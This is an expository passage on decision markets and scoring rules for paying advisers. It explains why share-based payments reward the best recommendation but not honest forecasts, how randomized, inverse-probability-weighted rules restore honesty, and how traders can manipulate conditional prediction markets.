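2. Now suppose the adviser reports Z. Because Z is an equal mixture of X and Y, an honest report of Z earns the average of what that report would earn if the truth were X and what it would earn if the truth were Y.
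3. Neither of those two amounts can be more than h, since an adviser facing X or Y would then do better by lying. Their average is h, so both must equal h.

An adviser who knows that a plan will bring in exactly $5 million can therefore describe it as the uncertain plan Z and lose nothing. The firm gets the best plan and the right average, but the adviser has no financial reason to report accurately how uncertain the outcome is.

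The theorem has two exceptions. First, the payment can punish an adviser if an outcome they called impossible happens, so it can deter an adviser who recommends Z from describing Z as X. Second, the theorem excludes actions with the lowest or highest possible expected utility, because these can't be made slightly worse or better, respectively.

The adviser also gains nothing by lying about these other features, so an adviser with even a slight preference for honesty would report them truthfully. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the proof does not cover advisers who use their accuracy scores only to break ties between recommendations that would earn them equal amounts from the shares.

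A payment for accuracy can't work exactly like such a tiebreaker, because even a small one could change the recommendation when two actions are close, but a small one can come near it. Take the earlier choice between launching a product for an average profit of $4.5 million and canceling it for a certain $0. Suppose the firm pays the adviser 1% of the profit plus $1,000 times the Brier score of its forecast. Launching earns the adviser an average of $45,000 plus $100, while canceling earns it $1,000. With ten possible outcomes, an honest forecast has an average Brier score between 0.1 and 1, so the average accuracy payment can differ by at most $900 between two actions. It can change the recommendation only if their average profits differ by less than $90,000. In exchange, the accuracy payment gives the adviser a strict incentive to report the whole distribution truthfully.

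The decision maker may also need less than the full distribution. Chen and colleagues value an accurate forecast because it helps the decision maker understand and plan for the effects of its choice. For example, a firm might want the full range of likely sales to decide how much stock to order. It could instead make the order part of the recommendation and ask the adviser to choose among "launch with 5,000 units", "launch with 20,000 units" and "cancel". An adviser with a share in the profit would then want to find the best option, and the firm wouldn't need the sales forecast to decide how much to order. This works only if the firm can list its later choices in advance.

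### When the decision maker knows something the adviser doesn't

So far, the adviser has known everything relevant to the choice. But a firm may have a confidential test result or a private offer from a partner that could change which action is best. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the decision maker observe private evidence before acting. The adviser doesn't see this evidence, so it recommends an action for each possible observation. It also reports how likely each observation is and how well the recommended action would do after it.

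Suppose the decision maker will run a private test before funding A or B. The adviser holds these beliefs:

| Test result | Probability | A's chance of success | B's chance of success | Best project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.25 | A |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |

On average, A still succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. But the best advice is now "A if the result is good, B if it is bad", which succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.52.

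One ordinary share is enough to make the adviser give this advice. To learn more, the decision maker can sell separate shares for each result. For example, a "good-result share" pays only if the test result is good. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these Arrow-Debreu shares, after the economists' term for a security that pays a fixed amount if a particular event occurs and nothing otherwise.

In this example, a good-result share is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the adviser before the test, and a bad-result share is worth 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Let M(e) be the value the adviser reports for a share tied to result e, and Q(e) the probability it reports for that result. A payment that rewards both kinds of report is

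s = 2Q(e) − ΣQ² + 2M(e) × y − ΣM²

where e is the result that appears, y is the utility obtained, and the sums run over all possible results. (This is twice the simplest example that Oesterheld and Conitzer give, for utilities that are always positive.) The first two terms are the Brier score for forecasting the test. The last two sell shares in the same way as Othman and Sandholm's payment. The decision maker can recover the ordinary success rates by dividing, since 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7.

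The Brier score is safe to use here because the test comes before the decision, and nothing the adviser says can change the test's result. The decision maker can therefore strictly reward the forecast of the evidence, but not a full forecast of the outcome.

An honest adviser buys 0.84 good-result shares and 0.2 bad-result shares for a total of 0.1864, and expects a profit of the same amount. If it recommended A after either result, its expected profit would fall only to 0.1828. A single ordinary share would give it a larger incentive to avoid this mistake, which would lower its expected payment from 0.52 to 0.50. A decision maker who worries about careless advice for unlikely results can therefore add ordinary shares to the formula. In any case, the decision maker must give the adviser some shares that pay after each result, because an adviser who holds only good-result shares has no reason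 to think about what the firm should do after a bad one.

With several kinds of shares, the rule that the number of shares must never fall as the reported value rises becomes a condition called cyclic monotonicity. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain this condition in terms of trading. If an adviser buys and sells shares in tiny steps and ends with its original holdings, it must have paid nothing overall, so it can't make money just by trading away from those holdings and back.

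### Decision makers who don't maximize an average

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the decision maker maximizes expected utility. Chen and colleagues allow a wider class of preferences, in which the decision maker can rank probability distributions over outcomes in any way. In their model, the adviser recommends an action and forecasts its outcomes, the decision maker follows the recommendation, and an ordinary scoring rule determines the adviser's payment. Chen and colleagues call the scoring rule a recommendation rule if an adviser who maximizes their expected score always recommends the action that the decision maker would most prefer if they shared the adviser's beliefs.

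They prove that, when there are at least two actions, such a rule exists exactly when the preferences have a convex weak utility representation. This is a convex function G that assigns a higher number to one distribution than to another whenever the decision maker strictly prefers it. The representation is "weak" because the function may assign different numbers to distributions between which the decision maker is indifferent. (They also require the function to have a supporting slope everywhere, including at the boundary where some probabilities are zero.)

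The decision maker constructs the payment by using G as the curve for a proper scoring rule. An honest forecast then has an expected score of G, so the adviser earns the most by recommending the action with the highest G, which is also the one the decision maker prefers. When there are two outcomes and G(p) = p², this is Othman and Sandholm's payment.

The proof in the other direction uses the fact that an adviser's best expected score is a convex function of the outcome distribution. If no convex function represents the decision maker's preferences, then for some pair of distributions, the adviser expects to score at least as much from the one the decision maker likes less. An adviser who believes that one action leads to the worse distribution and all the others lead to the better one has no reason to avoid recommending the worse action.

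Some reasonable preferences fail this test. A hospital with one dose of a drug and two equally needy patients might prefer a fair coin toss to giving the dose to either patient for certain. The toss is the midpoint between those two choices, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so no recommendation rule would lead an adviser to suggest the toss. For preferences that pass the test, a random choice is never better than the best single action, so the adviser only needs to name one action.

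Chen and colleagues add that if G is strictly convex, the payment also strictly rewards an honest forecast of the recommended action's outcome distribution. This is compatible with Theorem 3.1 because the two results apply to different preferences. With three or more outcomes, a decision maker who maximizes expected utility has no strictly convex G. As the previous section showed, a strictly convex G would rank X or Y above a slightly improved Z, but such a decision maker prefers the improved Z. This conflict does not arise with only two outcomes.

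For expected-utility maximizers, the two papers describe the same payments. Chen and colleagues' construction gives a fixed share if G is expected utility, and the sale of shares at a rising price if G is an increasing convex function of expected utility. Chen and colleagues left open whether preferences without a strictly convex representation could still allow strict rewards for a full forecast. Theorem 3.1 rules this out for expected-utility maximizers when there are three or more outcomes.

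A strictly convex G would suit a decision maker who dislikes uncertainty itself, and so likes Z less than at least one of X and Y. Ordinary aversion to financial risk is different, because a decision maker can express it by giving less weight to each additional dollar, as the firm with square-root utility does. That firm still maximizes its average utility, so Theorem 3.1 applies to it.

### Does anyone have to specify the utility function?

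Shares pay the adviser in units of the decision maker's utility. Hudson objects that this requires the decision maker to specify a utility function, which is often difficult. A firm that cares only about profit can read its utility from its accounts, but a government choosing a health policy, or a person asking an AI system for life advice, would struggle to assign a number to every possible result.

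But the decision maker doesn't need to do this in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer's formula uses the utility of only one outcome, the one that actually occurs, and the decision maker can judge that outcome after seeing it. The adviser doesn't need to know the utility function either. (Chen and colleagues make the same observation about their recommendation rules, where the adviser needs only the payment formula.) The arrangement could work as follows:

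1. The adviser forecasts the full distribution of outcomes for every action.
2. The decision maker compares the forecasts using its own judgment of how good the outcomes would be, chooses the action it considers best, and calculates its expected utility m.
3. The decision maker sees the outcome, decides how much utility y it brought, and pays the adviser by the formula.

Whatever the decision maker's utility function, an honest report earns the adviser at least as much as any other. If the adviser is unsure what the decision maker values, honesty can be strictly better, even for details that Theorem 3.1 would otherwise leave unrewarded. For example, an adviser might not know whether a firm cares about profit or about its square root. Describing X as Z makes no difference if the firm cares about profit. If it cares about the square root, the description lowers the calculated value from 2.24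 to 1.91, which earns the adviser less if the number of shares rises with m. The adviser also has a reason to describe every action honestly if it can't tell which one the decision maker will choose. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies when the adviser knows the utility function.

The arrangement requires the adviser to trust the decision maker. A decision maker who judges the outcome privately can save money by claiming to be disappointed, and an adviser who expects this has less reason to give good advice. Using a published measure, such as audited profit, solves this problem, but only if the decision maker can find one that reflects what it wants.

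Hudson also argues that paying by utility can fail when an outcome changes the decision maker's utility function or ability to report honestly. This can happen even if the decision maker judges outcomes afterwards. Suppose a reader asks which news service to use and pays the adviser according to how satisfied they are a year later. The adviser may earn the most by recommending a service that changes the reader's views until they are satisfied with it, even if the reader would have rejected that result at the start. The reader could judge the year by their original values instead, but they would have to record those values in enough detail to cover results they hadn't foreseen, which brings back the difficulty of specifying utility.

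Hudson's alternative scores at least two advisers against one another on accuracy alone. The decision maker still has to compare the forecasts and decide which action looks best, as in step 2 above, but nobody has to rate the outcome afterwards. This is an advantage when the advice could influence the rater. The advantage is much smaller for a firm with reliable accounts, and paying a share requires only one adviser.

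## Can a decision maker get honest forecasts for the options it rejects?

An adviser who holds a share has no reason to describe the rejected projects accurately, and under the max rule no other payment can strictly reward accurate forecasts of them either.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives a way to get honest forecasts for rejected options. The decision maker uses the forecasts to assign every action a nonzero probability, then draws one action at random using those probabilities. It scores the forecast for that action with an ordinary strictly proper rule and divides the score by the probability of drawing it, a step called inverse-probability weighting.

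### Why the weights cancel

Suppose project A succeeds with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.25. The decision maker has a 0.99 probability of funding the project with the higher forecast and a 0.01 probability of funding the other. The table shows what an honest adviser can earn under the Brier rule.

| Project drawn | Outcome | Probability | Brier score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
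| A | Success | 0.4950 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| A | Failure | 0.4950 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| B | Success | 0.0025 | −0.125 | −12.5 |
| B | Failure | 0.0075 | 0.875 | 87.5 |

A contributes 0.99 × 0.505 ≈ 0.5 to the adviser's average payment. B is drawn once in a hundred decisions but then pays 62.5 on average, so it contributes 0.625. The total is 1.125, and it doesn't change if the decision maker changes the draw probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the payments for B shrink to −0.3125 and 2.1875, but B is drawn forty times as often.

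The adviser no longer gains by understating A as 0.2. The lie still makes B the favorite, but being the favorite doesn't affect B's contribution to the adviser's average payment. The less accurate forecast for A lowers A's contribution from 0.5 to 0.32 and the total to 0.945.

The same cancellation works for any number of actions and outcomes. Let d(a) be the draw probability of action a, q(a, ω) the probability the adviser gives to outcome ω if the decision maker takes that action, and s the ordinary score of its reported forecast. The adviser's expected payment is

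Σ d(a) × q(a, ω) × s(a, ω) / d(a) = Σ q(a, ω) × s(a, ω)

where both sums run over all actions and outcomes. The right-hand side is what the adviser would expect if the decision maker could try every action and score every forecast. Honesty maximizes each action's part of the sum, so it maximizes the whole.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's score by its chance of being chosen. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded every question.

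### Randomizing without weighting

The division is essential. If the decision maker keeps the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 but pays the plain Brier score, an honest adviser earns 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.625 = 0.501 on average. An adviser who reports A as 0.2 earns 0.99 × 0.625 + 0.01 × 0.32 = 0.622. Almost all of the original incentive to misreport remains, which explains why Othman and Sandholm remarked that trivial randomization doesn't help.

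Only a lot more randomness would remove the incentive to lie. For A and B, lying is profitable unless the lower-ranked project is drawn with a probability of at least 38%. If two projects have nearly equal chances of success that add up to less than 1, the draw must be almost even. The forecasts then hardly influence the decision, so there is little reason to pay for them.

### Why every action needs a chance

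Chen and colleagues say a decision rule has full support if it gives every action a positive probability after every possible report. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that full support is necessary for honesty to be strictly best whatever probabilities the decision maker ends up using to draw an action. They want this stronger guarantee because, when several advisers report in turn, a later report can change those probabilities.

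The earlier argument about Ann and Ben, who agree about A but disagree about B, proves this too. If some final set of forecasts gives B no chance of being drawn, only A's outcome can affect the payment. Ann and Ben then have the same best report, which can't be honest for both of them.

Full support is also sufficient, because the decision maker can always divide a strictly proper score by the draw probability.

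Theorem 4.2 describes all the payments that provide this guarantee. Let P be the table of reported forecasts, G a strictly convex function of the whole table, and G′(a, ω) its slope in the entry for action a and outcome ω. If the decision maker draws action a and sees outcome ω, the payment is

G(P) − ΣP × G′ + G′(a, ω) / d(a)

where the sum runs over every entry in the table. This is the general formula for ordinary scoring rules with one change, the division of the last term by the draw probability.

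The choice of G affects how the adviser's risk is distributed. Suppose G is the sum of the squared chances of success, p(A)² + p(B)². The adviser then pays G whatever happens, and receives 2p(A)/d(A) if A is drawn and succeeds, or 2p(B)/d(B) if B is drawn and succeeds. This is equivalent to buying Othman and Sandholm's shares in both projects, with larger payouts for unlikely draws. At draw probabilities of 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, an honest adviser pays 0.3125 and receives 1.01 if A is drawn and succeeds, or 50 if B is. It can lose at most 0.3125, whereas it could lose 12.5 under the weighted Brier rule.

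#### A small exception for a single adviser

A single adviser's own report sets the draw probabilities, which leaves a little room for rules without full support. Chen and Kash give an example in which the decision maker draws each project with a probability proportional to its forecast. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.25, it draws A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Using the same G as above, the payment is

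- 2(p(A) + p(B)) − p(A)² − p(B)² if the chosen project succeeds;
- −p(A)² − p(B)² if it fails.

An honest adviser receives 1.1875 for a success and −0.3125 for a failure, for an average of 0.3125. It could rule B out by forecasting a zero chance of success, but its average would fall to 0.25. Honesty is therefore strictly best, even though some reports rule B out.

Theorem 4.3 shows how little this exception offers. The reports that rule out an action are "nowhere dense", which means that they can't fill even a tiny region of the possible forecasts. In the example, any forecast for B above zero, however small, gives B a chance again. A decision maker who wants to rule out every project with a forecast below 0.1 can't use the exception. (Theorem 4.4 gives the exact condition, which is that the payment formula still holds if G has zero slope for every action the report rules out.)

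The proportional rule also keeps the payments small, but it works only if the adviser whose report sets the draw probabilities is paid for that report alone. Suppose a second adviser earns the difference between the payment for its own report and the payment for the previous one. If the previous report gave the two projects 0.8 and 0.7 and the second adviser agrees, Chen and Kash show that its best response is to report 0.75 for both. This lowers the payment for its own report by 0.005 on average, but it makes the worse project more likely to be drawn, which lowers the payment for the previous report by 0.01. Dividing by the actual draw probabilities, as Theorem 4.2 requires, removes this incentive.

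### What randomizing costs

The decision maker must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. If success is worth $1 million, funding B instead of A once in a hundred decisions costs $2,500 per decision on average. A firm might accept that cost for better information, but taking the worse action would be much harder to accept if it could bankrupt the firm, or if the actions were medical treatments and the forecasts had just shown one of them to be harmful.

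The decision maker can make the bad draw rarer only by paying more when it happens. Chen and colleagues prove in the 2011 paper that if an action's draw probability can come arbitrarily close to zero, the amount the decision maker might owe has no limit.

They therefore propose a decision rule called approx-max for a decision maker with a fixed budget. For each action, the rule divides the largest possible unweighted payment by the budget to find the lowest draw probability the budget allows. It then gives the remaining probability to the best action. The advisers' expected payments don't depend on the draw probabilities, so no other way of favoring that action would cost less.

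Suppose the decision maker pays only for improvements on starting forecasts of 0.5 for both projects. An honest adviser leaves A's forecast unchanged and improves B's, which earns at most 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375 before weighting. With a budget of 10 points, B needs a draw probability of at least 0.0375, which leaves at most 0.9625 for A. With 100 points, B's probability can fall to 0.00375. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1, no decision rule can stay within the budget.

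Large payments also make it less plausible that the adviser cares only about its average pay. An adviser that usually earns 0.505 but occasionally owes 12.5 or receives 87.5 may well prefer a smaller, steadier income, and could distort its forecasts to get one.

#### Will the decision maker honor the draw?

Chen and colleagues (2011) doubt that a decision maker will follow a random draw that picks the worse option. In their example, a project manager asks which of two software developers is more likely to finish on time. After learning the answer, the manager must still be willing to hire the slower developer if the draw says so. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and expect that decision makers will need a more credible arrangement before they can use decision markets in practice.

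The adviser doesn't need to know the draw probabilities in advance. According to the 2014 paper, the decision maker can read the forecasts first and then choose any probabilities above zero. But the adviser must believe that the draw will be real. If it expects the decision maker to fund the favorite every time and still divide the score by 0.99, it again has an incentive to misreport, because understating A as 0.2 earns 0.631 instead of 0.505.

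A decision maker could make its promise more believable by having an outside party run the draw. The outside party should also record the probabilities beforehand. Otherwise, if B was drawn and failed, the decision maker could claim that B's draw probability had been 0.1 rather than 0.01 and pay 8.75 instead of 87.5.

The decision maker can also reward dishonesty by unintentionally using the wrong selection probabilities. Suppose it divides by 0.01 when the lower-ranked project is drawn, but actually draws that project only 0.5% of the time. An honest adviser then earns 0.815 on average, while one who forecasts 0.33 for A and 0.34 for B earns 0.833. A computer can draw with known probabilities, but a committee that occasionally overrules the forecasts has no reliable probability to divide by.

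### Turning the forecasts into tradable securities

Many people find trading more familiar than reporting probabilities. In a prediction market, traders buy securities that pay $1 if a particular event happens, so a price of $0.30 can serve as a forecast of 30%. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, adapt this to decisions by having a security for every combination of action and outcome. A security pays $1/d(a) if the decision maker draws action a and the outcome occurs, where d(a) is the probability of drawing a. Otherwise it pays nothing. For example, if B is drawn with probability 0.01, the security for B succeeding pays $100 if B is drawn and succeeds. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that this payout gives traders the same expected profit as the weighted scoring rule.

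The risks are different, however. Under the scoring rule, an adviser owes nothing for a forecast about an action the decision maker doesn't draw. In the securities market, traders pay for their shares upfront and get no refund if the decision maker draws another action, but traders who only buy can't lose more than they paid.

Wang and Pfeiffer illustrate this with a market whose creator sets prices using the logarithmic rule. The market initially forecasts a 50% chance of success for each of two projects. A trader buys two failure shares in the first project and one success share in the second, which changes the forecasts to 12% and 73%. The table shows the largest possible losses in this example at two draw probabilities for the first project, which has the worse forecast.

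| First project's draw probability | Trader's worst loss, scoring rule | Trader's worst loss, securities | Creator's worst loss, scoring rule | Creator's worst loss, securities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.87 | 2.05 | 1.13 | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 143 | 2.05 | 57 | 198 |

The trader's worst loss is the same in both securities market rows, but the market creator's is about a hundred times larger in the second. The creator also can't know in advance how much money to set aside, because traders may buy any number of shares.

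Wang and Pfeiffer explain the difference as a lottery added to the scoring rule. Buying one success share and one failure share in the same project costs $1 and leaves the forecast unchanged. The pair pays 1/d(a) if the project is selected, whether it succeeds or fails, making it a lottery ticket with an average profit of zero. An outside insurer could take over this risk by selling such tickets short, collecting the price now and owing the prize later. The market creator would then know its largest possible loss beforehand and could favor the best action more strongly. Wang and Pfeiffer acknowledge that a real insurer might charge for this.

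### Learning from rare, large payments

The proofs assume an adviser that can calculate its expected payment. A machine-learning system usually has to learn which reports earn more by trying different ones and observing the rewards, which is difficult when most of the information comes from rare draws.

If the decision maker draws the two projects with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the honest adviser's weighted Brier payment averages 1.125, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. Understating A as 0.2 lowers the average payment by only 0.18. Estimating the average payment for honesty with a standard error of half that reduction would take about 7,000 decisions. If the decision maker drew both projects with equal probability, about 50 would be enough.

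Subtracting a constant from every Brier score before dividing can reduce the noise without changing the incentives. With a constant of 0.625, the system would need about 2,300 decisions instead of 7,000. But the worst payment would drop from −12.5 to −75, so this would suit a program better than a person who would have to pay that amount.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested weighted scores on simulated learning agents. A decision maker had to choose between two urns. Each urn was either desirable, with two-thirds red balls, or undesirable, with one-third. Each agent received private information about the urns, saw the previous agent's forecasts and revised them. The agents then adjusted their forecasting methods to increase their own scores.

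With a randomized decision rule and weighted scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the group learned as efficiently as a single agent that received all the information. When the decision maker used a deterministic rule instead, agents began to manipulate their reports, although the decisions were often surprisingly good. Agents can therefore learn to report truthfully from these payments by trial and error, at least with two options. With dozens of options, the decision maker would have to draw most of them with small probability, and the payments would be much noisier.

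## Does a market of many advisers remove the problem?

Randomizing rewards honesty, but the decision maker must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. Competition between advisers seems like a way to avoid this. If one adviser misstates a forecast, another should be able to earn money by correcting it, so the decision maker could always take the action that looks best.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a market in 1999. The decision maker opens one prediction market per action, and the price in each market forecasts the outcome if the decision maker takes that action. When trading ends, the decision maker takes the action with the best price, observes the outcome and settles that action's market. The decision maker also voids the other markets and reverses their trades, so nobody gains or loses from them. Hanson recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a later post on the blog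 Overcoming Bias, that he soon called the idea "futarchy" when he applied it to government.

In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson gives the example of a government deciding whether to move troops. Traders would estimate the chance of war if the troops move and if they stay, and the government would compare the two prices. A company could similarly compare its expected share price with and without its current chief executive.

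### Paying traders for improvements

A market on a specialized question may attract too few traders to produce a useful price. *A Simple Decision Market Model*, by Grainger, Sun and colleagues, reviews a further, theoretical obstacle: when one trader's gain is another's loss, rational traders who want only to profit have no reason to trade with each other. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) set out to overcome the problem of thin markets with the market scoring rule, under which the organizer subsidizes the traders.

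The organizer posts a starting forecast, and any trader may replace the current forecast with their own. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their forecast and pays the score of the forecast they replaced. Suppose a trader raises a forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 under the Brier rule. If the event happens, the trader earns 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If it doesn't, the trader loses 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. A trader who believes 0.7 therefore expects to earn 0.08, and one who agrees with the current forecast has nothing to gain by changing it.

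Each trader pays the previous trader's score, so the scores between the first and last forecasts cancel. The organizer pays only the last forecast's score minus the first's. If the first forecast is 0.5, that is at most 0.5 under the Brier rule, however many people trade.

A trader can't change the score of the previous forecast, so the best replacement is still an honest one. This holds for myopic traders, who consider only what they will earn from the current trade. It also requires the organizer to eventually score the forecast, and in Hanson's decision market, whether that happens depends on the prices themselves.

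### Pushing up the price of the worse project

Othman and Sandholm give an example with two projects priced at 0.80 and 0.20. A trader knows that the first price is right, but that the second project's true chance of success is 0.75.

An automated market maker can run a market scoring rule by selling shares at a price that moves with each trade. Each share pays $1 if the project succeeds. If the price rises by one cent for every hundredth of a share sold, the market is equivalent to the Brier rule at a quarter of its usual size. The table shows what a trader can earn in this case.

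| Final price of project 1 | Final price of project 2 | Project funded | True chance of success | Trader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Just above 0.80 | 2 | 0.75 | About $0.15 |

If the trader corrects the second price to 0.75, the decision maker still funds project 1 and voids the trade. To get paid for the correction, the trader has to push the price past 0.80. This means buying 0.6 shares at an average price of $0.50, for a total of $0.30. The shares are worth 0.6 × 0.75 = $0.45 on average, so the trader gains $0.15. Pushing the price from 0.75 to 0.80 loses the trader only about a tenth of a cent on average.

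The single adviser in the two-project example lost money through this kind of exaggeration, by overstating project B. But the market also pays the trader for the large improvement on the old price of 0.20, which more than covers the loss from the small exaggeration.

Another trader who knows the truth has no financial reason to correct the overpricing. Moving the second price back to 0.75 would return the money to project 1, and the decision maker would void the correcting trade, so the trader would neither gain nor lose by it. A trader who cared even slightly about the decision might make the correction anyway, but the first trader could then push the price up again and would have a financial reason to do so.

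### Talking down the better option

Chen and colleagues use their solar and wind example to describe a different manipulation. The company will invest in whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

If this trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, voids the solar market and pays the trader nothing. The trader can instead lower solar to 1/3 and claim that wind has no chance at all. The company then invests in solar, and under the Brier rule the trader expects to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The trader loses nothing on the false wind forecast, because the company voids that market.

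A later trader would undo this lie. Raising wind from 0 back to 2/5 would make it the company's choice again, so the company would score the correction, which would earn 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 on average. The correction would also void the solar market and eliminate the first trader's profit. The manipulation therefore works best for someone who trades last, as Chen and colleagues assume their trader does. The first trader could also make a correction less profitable by lowering wind only to 0.33, just below solar, because restoring it to 0.4 would then earn about 0.01.

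Other advisers have an incentive to correct a price that someone has pushed too low, because the correction gets that option chosen and they are paid for it. They have no such incentive when an option is overpriced, because correcting the price gets the option rejected and the correction voided. Closing the market at an unpredictable time would therefore make it riskier to understate wind's prospects, but it would do little against the overpricing in Othman and Sandholm's example.

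A trader can have a reason to lie even when their information is favorable. In a 2011 example by Chen and colleagues, a project manager is choosing between two software developers, and the market estimates their chances of finishing on time at 60% and 80%. A trader believes the first developer's chance is 70%. The second developer is still the better choice, but the trader earns nothing unless the manager hires the first. By lowering the market's estimate for the second developer below 70%, the trader gets the first one hired and is paid for raising the first developer's estimate from 60% to 70%.

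### Why no pricing rule is safe

Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 8 shows that under every pricing rule for this kind of market, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can sometimes gain by making the worse action look better.

A trader who buys a project's shares while its price rises from 0.20 to 0.80 pays less than 0.80 per share on average. If the project's true chance of success lies between that average price and 0.80, the trader makes a profit by overpricing it, and the decision maker funds the wrong project. Changing the pricing rule can move the average but can't raise it to 0.80.

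The price in the example rises steadily and averages 0.50, so the trader would profit even if project 2 had a 0.55 chance of success. The shares would still cost $0.30 and would be worth $0.33. The trader would gain three cents by reducing the decision maker's chance of success by 25 percentage points.

The logarithmic market maker, which applies the logarithmic scoring rule, offers no worst-case guarantee. It sells many more shares at low prices. For the same small price change, it sells about 250 times as many at 0.001 as at 0.5. Suppose project 1 has a 0.8 chance of success and is priced correctly, while project 2 has a 0.2 chance and a price of 0.001. A trader can raise the second price to 0.8 by buying 8.29 shares at an average of about $0.194. Each share has an expected value of $0.20 if the decision maker funds project 2, so the trader's expected profit is about five cents. With a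 low enough starting price, a trader can profit in this way from a project with almost no chance of success.

Othman and Sandholm therefore constructed pricing rules that limit the damage. The market maker sells relatively few shares at low prices, which raises the average price a manipulator pays. With the steadily rising price, the average is at least half the final price, so overpricing is profitable only if the worse project has more than half the better project's chance of success. If the number of shares sold at each price is proportional to the eighth power of the price, that threshold rises to 90%.

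The second rule gives traders very little reason to correct low prices. Correcting a forecast from 0.2 to 0.3 earns about 1/20,000 as much as correcting one from 0.8 to 0.9, whereas both corrections earn the same under the steadily rising price. A decision maker whose options all have poor prospects would get almost no information from such a market unless the market greatly increased every payment.

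These limits also assume that the better project is priced correctly. They don't stop the last trader from pushing its price down, because a voided trade costs the trader nothing under any pricing rule.

The weighted, randomized market from the previous section removes both manipulations, but its rewards are variable and the possible losses are large. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) seeks to avoid these drawbacks. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions through markets as a hard problem, and cites Othman and Sandholm's manipulation as its example.

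### Two other ways to run the market

Othman and Sandholm also examined two markets that do not void trades. In the first, called joint elicitation, traders buy contracts on combinations of an action and an outcome, such as "the firm funds B and B succeeds". The decision maker calculates B's chance of success by dividing the price of that contract by the total price of all contracts on B.

The last trader can profit by changing the decision, because these contracts are also bets on which project the firm funds. Suppose everyone expects the firm to fund A, so "B succeeds" costs $0.025 and "B fails" costs $0.075. B's implied chance of success is 0.25, against 0.5 for A. The last trader buys "B succeeds" until it costs slightly more than "B fails". B's implied chance is now above 0.5, so the firm funds B. The trader paid less than $0.08 for each contract, and each is now worth $0.25, because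 the firm will fund B and B still has a 0.25 chance of success.

Grainger and colleagues later built a joint-elicitation market that always selects the best action, given a particular selection and payout rule. It can pay traders before the final outcome is known, which would be useful for projects that take decades. But they assume that traders are myopic, and they acknowledge that this assumption removes the problem of strategic trading in the last round. Their result therefore doesn't address Othman and Sandholm's objection.

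In the second alternative, traders bet on whether the desired outcome will occur, whatever the decision maker does. The market has only one price, and the decision maker never has to void any bets. Othman and Sandholm found that this design puts traders in a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each trader's best choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. The decision maker also can't tell from a single price which action is best, and a trader who has bet against success gains from a bad decision.

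### What several advisers can earn money for

These failures concern particular markets, but Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what any payment scheme for several advisers could achieve. In their model, each adviser has private evidence, and everyone starts with the same beliefs about what that evidence might be and what it would imply. A scheme is truthful if it has an equilibrium in which the decision maker always takes the action that is best given everyone's evidence. In an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing only their own behavior.

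Oesterheld and Conitzer give examples of such schemes. In one, each adviser reports their own evidence and recommends an action for every combination of evidence the others might report. The decision maker takes each adviser's recommendation for the evidence the others actually reported, and chooses among these by majority vote. It then pays each adviser in shares, using the formula for a single adviser with the other advisers' evidence in place of the decision maker's private test.

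Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 6.1 shows that a truthful scheme must use that formula if the advisers' information is what they call generic. Information is generic if, whatever the other advisers report, an adviser's own evidence could still justify any belief about which action is best and what would follow from it. In that case, the decision maker must pay each adviser by a rule that would also work if that adviser were the only one, so the single-adviser restrictions apply to every adviser separately.

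#### No bets on failure

One consequence is that no adviser can be allowed to profit from the failure of the decision maker's project. This rules out short selling, in which traders sell shares they don't own in the hope that the price will fall. An adviser with a short position would want the decision maker to take the worst action available.

This restriction is substantial because ordinary prediction markets rely on traders who bet against overpriced events. An adviser can still express bad news by holding fewer shares, as under Othman and Sandholm's single-adviser payment. The ban applies when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, so it doesn't rule out bets on failure in the weighted, randomized market.

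#### No reward for changing the decision maker's mind

A prediction market pays traders for moving the price towards the truth. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, under their condition, a decision maker cannot pay for advice in a similar way so that the largest payments go to advisers whose evidence changes the decision.

Suppose an adviser will run a test with two equally likely results:

| Test result | A's chance of success | B's chance of success | Best project |
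|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.50 | 0.25 | A |
| Second result | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

Without the test, A's average chance of success is 0.3 and B's is 0.375, so the decision maker would fund B. The first result changes that decision and raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, while the second confirms the decision to fund B. But the best project has a 0.5 chance of success in both cases, so if the two results also imply the same beliefs about the other advisers' evidence, the adviser must expect the same payment after either one. If reporting the first result paid more, the adviser would have a reason to report it after seeing the second.

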